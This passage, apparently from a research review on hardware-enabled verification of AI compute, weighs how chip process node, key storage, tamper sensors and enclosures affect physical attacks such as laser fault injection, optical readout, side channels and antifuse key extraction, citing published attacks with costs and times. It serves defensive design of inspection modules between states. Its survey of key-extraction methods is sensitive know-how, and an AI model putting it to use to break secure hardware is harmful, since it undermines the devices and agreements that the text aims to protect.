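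Fault injection forces a chip to make mistakes, for example by briefly disturbing its voltage or hitting it with a laser. A well-timed fault can make a processor skip a security check. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the first laser attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer to cause random faults. Researchers later changed single bits or bytes on a 350 nm microcontroller. According to the review, such precise faults are still possible on modern chips, although the node imposes some limits.

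The RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar, has dedicated protection against faults. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks that nevertheless broke its secure start-up process, using voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. Some let the attackers run unverified software or reopen disabled debugging ports.

### Reading a chip through its back

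Attackers, like inspectors, can use infrared light to look at a chip from behind, even while it is running. Transistors glow faintly when they switch. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes using this glow on the RP2350 to narrow down where to aim a laser.

A laser can also read stored bits. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), researchers used a laser spot about 1 µm wide to scan a programmable chip made at 60 nm. The spot was far larger than a transistor but smaller than the 7 × 9 µm area they examined for each one-bit register. A register holding a 1 looked different from one holding a 0, and their software read every bit correctly.

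The chip held a 128-bit encryption key protected by masking, which splits each secret bit into several random shares that reveal the bit only when combined. Reading the key took 65 minutes with three shares per bit and 108 minutes with five. Laboratories charge $300 an hour for such a microscope and its operator, so the scans would cost $325 and $540.

A register in a single-purpose chip is smaller. If it takes up as much area as six logic gates, it covers about 33 µm² at 130 nm and 2 µm² at 28 nm, based on the densities that CMP lists. A spot 1 µm across would fit into it about 33 times at 130 nm but only twice at 28 nm. Attackers can shrink the spot to about 0.2 µm by pressing a special lens against the silicon, and a spot that size would fit about 50 times even at 28 nm. An older node thus allows optical attacks with simpler equipment, but 28 nm isn't small enough to prevent them.

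Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, argue that optical attacks become harder at 7 nm and below, where even a 0.2 µm spot covers a cluster of gates and the combined signal may be impossible to interpret. They also report that researchers have read the contents of 14 nm memory. Memory is easier to read than scattered logic because its cells form a regular grid, so a small node protects logic better than memory.

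### Side channels and attacks around the chip

Side-channel attacks infer secrets from measurements such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. By the earlier estimate, going from 130 nm to 28 nm cuts the energy per operation to about an eighth, which should weaken the signal from switching transistors. This supports the Flashbots claim, though the difficulty of an attack also depends on the noise and the attacker's equipment.

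Transistors also leak a little current when they aren't switching, and the amount depends on the data they hold. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), this leakage has become more significant on advanced nodes. *ASCENT* (2024) concludes that attacks exploiting it have become a greater threat as features have shrunk. For this kind of side channel, the opposite of the Flashbots claim is true.

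Other attacks avoid the die. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on server processors that are supposed to keep data secret from the machine's owner. In both, the attacker places a device between the memory modules and their sockets. The processors encrypt what they send to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which the attacker can exploit. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker can extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. These processors have much smaller features than any mature chip.

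A mature node may even leave memory more exposed to attack. At 130 nm, the gateway described earlier would need separate memory chips, and the owner could tap the wires between those chips and the gateway.

| Attack | Effect of a smaller node | Basis for this |
|---|---|---|
| Contact probing and circuit editing | Harder | Size and number of wires, without a measured comparison between nodes |
| Optical reading | Harder, but feasible at 28 nm and in some cases at 14 nm | Experiments on several nodes |
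| Laser faults | Harder to aim | Successful attacks at 350 and 40 nm |
| Power use or emissions during switching | Probably harder | Lower energy per operation |
| Power leakage from idle transistors | Easier | Greater leakage on advanced nodes |
| Tapping external memory, or exploiting software | Little direct effect | Successful attacks on current server processors |

These experiments show that choosing 28 nm instead of 130 nm would not make a module safe from an attacker who has physical possession of it. They can't show how much effort a smaller node adds, because they used different chips with different protections.

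### Where a chip keeps its key

The type of memory that holds a key can matter more than the process node. Old chips often used metal fuses, which store a bit by being either blown or intact. On a chip from the 1970s, the gap in a blown fuse was about 700 nm wide and visible under a light microscope. Many newer chips use antifuses, which are programmed by a high voltage that punches through an insulating film as thin as 1 nm. An ordinary electron microscope can't show the damage, and manufacturers advertised antifuses as highly secure.

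Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, first considered cutting out and imaging each bit, which would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. They then found a much cheaper method on the RP2350. Programmed and unprogrammed bits hold electric charge differently under an ion beam, so they differ in brightness. After practice on blank chips, the attack requires one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. Twelve hours of equipment and labour would cost about $2,300 to $6,900 at the university rates given earlier.

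The simple form of the attack reveals only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is a 1. If a random 256-bit key filled both positions in 128 such pairs, about 152 bits of uncertainty would remain on average, far too many to guess. If each key bit instead sat beside an unprogrammed bit, the attack would reveal the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest ways to read the two bits separately.

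Raspberry Pi fixed several other weaknesses when it revised the chip, but its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says that this one remains. The company planned to advise customers on how to store secrets so that they stay safe even after a complete readout.

### Secrets and integrity

Reading out a module does much less harm if the module stores no long-lived key. Hepp and colleagues rate threats to confidentiality and integrity separately, and here the two need different protection. If the design is public and the module only hashes traffic that the owner already has, the owner learns almost nothing new by reading its circuit or registers. The other state still needs to know that the owner hasn't altered or replaced the module.

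A signing key helps expose an impostor, which can't produce valid signatures without the key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists the assumptions behind such keys, including that nobody obtained a copy during manufacture and that someone holding the chip can't extract the key cheaply. The attacks on the RP2350 show how easily the second assumption can fail.

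Without a key, the states need another way to recognise the module. They could guard the module and its cable continuously, so that anything arriving over the cable must have come from the module. Guarding matters more if the chip is made on a mature node, because more factories can make a convincing copy.

If a module does need a key, it should have its own, so that an owner who extracts the key can imitate only that module and not the whole batch. A temporary key that disappears when the power fails is even safer, though the attacks on running chips can extract it.

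### Who benefits from a published layout

Inspectors use a layout file to see what should be on a chip, but attackers can use the same file to find their target. In the 60 nm experiment, researchers needed 65 minutes to read a key split into three shares when they knew where the key registers were. When they didn't, reading even a key split into two shares took 24 hours and would have cost $7,200. Tan and colleagues likewise consider finding the right part of a chip one of the main obstacles to optical attacks.

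Flashbots notes that Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, rewards designs that are not public. Raspberry Pi favors openness instead. Its *Security through transparency* reports that a public contest with a $20,000 prize produced four valid attacks on the RP2350, all of which required physical access. The company could then fix most of the weaknesses.

Two states that inspect a module together both need its layout, so they have little choice but to share it. They could keep it from everyone else, which would make attacks by criminals or companies harder. But each state has to assume that the other can study the complete design and rehearse attacks on its own copies of the module.

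### Protections and their cost

Designers can add protections to the chip, its package or its surroundings. Several of them get in the inspectors' way.

| Protection | How it works | Main weakness or cost | Problem for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire mesh over the chip | Reacts when someone cuts a wire | Takes up space in the wiring and leaves the back exposed | Covers the layers below |
| Active coating on the back | Blocks light and detects removal | Needs special packaging | Blocks infrared inspection |
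| Heavily doped silicon | Absorbs infrared light | An attacker may thin the silicon | Blocks infrared inspection |
| Sensors | Trigger the erasure of secrets | May fail to react to an unfamiliar attack | Images don't show when a sensor will react |
| Masking | Splits secrets into random shares | Needs more registers and random bits | Adds logic to check |
| Keys from manufacturing variation | Derive a key from tiny differences between chips | Needs error correction | No layout shows the correct key |
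| Sealed enclosure | Shows or reacts to intrusion | Has to let heat out | Hides the module |

A mesh can't stop a skilled attacker with an ion beam. According to *Defense-in-Depth*, the attacker can drill between the wires of the mesh, or build a detour around a wire before cutting it.

Tamper sensors can fail if the chip's logic stops before it can respond to them. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Chypnosis* on 28 nm programmable chips with sensors meant to detect a stopped clock or an abnormal voltage. They lowered the supply voltage so quickly that the logic stopped while the registers kept their data. They then read secret bits with a laser and, in a separate attack, with radio-frequency signals sent through the power supply. Masking, which splits each secret into random shares, doesn't help against these attacks because an attacker can read all the shares at once.

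A sensor is harder to inspect than a logic gate because the voltage at which it reacts depends partly on doping, which ordinary images don't show. A factory could therefore make a sensor that looks right but never triggers. The states would have to test working samples by disturbing them, and could test only for attacks they had thought of.

Physical unclonable functions, or PUFs, are circuits that derive a key from manufacturing variation. Nobody has to load the key, so nobody in the supply chain can copy it at that step, and opening the chip may disturb the circuit enough to destroy the key. But a PUF relies on each chip differing from the others in ways too small to control. Flashbots suggests that changes to doping or to the insulating oxide, made to reduce this variation, may be among the hardest trojans to find with infrared images. Testing many chips would show whether their keys look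 random, but it might miss a hidden pattern known to the factory.

Extra logic also takes up space. Ansari examines a proposal to scatter security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across an AI chip. He considers that barely enough once designers add masking, voltage-disturbance detectors and constant-time cryptography. At the 130 nm scanning rate used earlier, imaging 40,000 transistors takes three minutes per layer. Tripling the block to 120,000 transistors would add only six minutes per layer, so a separate module could hold more protection without becoming much harder to image.

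Strong masking can still add a lot of overhead. The encryption circuit in the 60 nm experiment needs 38 fresh random bits per clock cycle with two shares and 230 with five. Flashbots' *Physically Secure Hardware* says the overhead of protecting against combined probing and fault injection is currently prohibitive. It adds that researchers have rarely measured how many faults an attacker can cause at once, so designers don't know how much protection is enough.

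The states could add some protections after inspection. For example, they could check a module in infrared, then cover it with epoxy or a mesh while both watch. Later inspectors could check the covering but not see the chip through it. If the states instead rely on a guarded room, they can leave the back of the chip exposed and repeat the infrared check whenever they like.

### Surviving an attack or leaving evidence

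Some researchers want devices that stay secure in an adversary's hands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and its guarantee processor. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it could erase the secrets inside or permanently disable the chip. An agreement could then cover sites that foreign inspectors rarely visit. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* notes that banks already depend on tamper-resistant modules to protect PINs in cash machines. However, a state can put far more resources into an attack than most thieves can.

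*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic modules. IBM and Private Machines sell them, and neither publishes much about how the protection works. Rival states could hardly accept a design that depends on such secrecy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that engineers haven't tested tamper protection extensively on high-performance AI chips, which give off much more heat than ordinary electronics. Enclosing only a small module would be easier, since the hashing circuits described earlier use about a watt.

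Ansari wants tampering to cost companies and well-funded criminals more than compliance, but he argues for a lower standard against states. A state with its own chip laboratory can defeat almost any device, so the aim should be to ensure that an attack leaves evidence, as in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thinks it implausible that even a state could edit thousands of chips one by one, and considers a trojan planted in a whole production run the more serious threat.

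Cankaya also doubts that anyone will soon build a device that can resist a highly capable state without physical protection. He would use cameras, sensors and guards from diverse backgrounds, with seals and PUFs only as additional layers. An attacker could practise in secret on a replica, but in the real data centre they would have to get past every layer each time, and one failure would expose the violation.

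Cankaya wants the optical parts of his system to be easy to swap, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory without warning. Two states could do the same with the modules they inspect. A larger node would make this cheaper because the laboratory could compare the removed module with its layout more easily. An owner who had rewired a module would risk being caught by a surprise inspection if the laboratory also photographed the wiring.

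Stealing a key may leave no evidence of tampering. An owner could record a module's power use without opening it, or tap its external memory and later remove the tap. Flashbots suggests making modules answer random challenges every few minutes or hours. A module that spent a day in a laboratory would miss some of these challenges, but one that kept running during the attack would still answer them.

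The evidence-based standard therefore suits a guarded module with no permanent secrets, where the weaker physical protection of a mature node matters little. A module that has to keep a key secret at an unguarded site needs an enclosure that can survive an attack, whether its chip is made at 130 nm or 28 nm.
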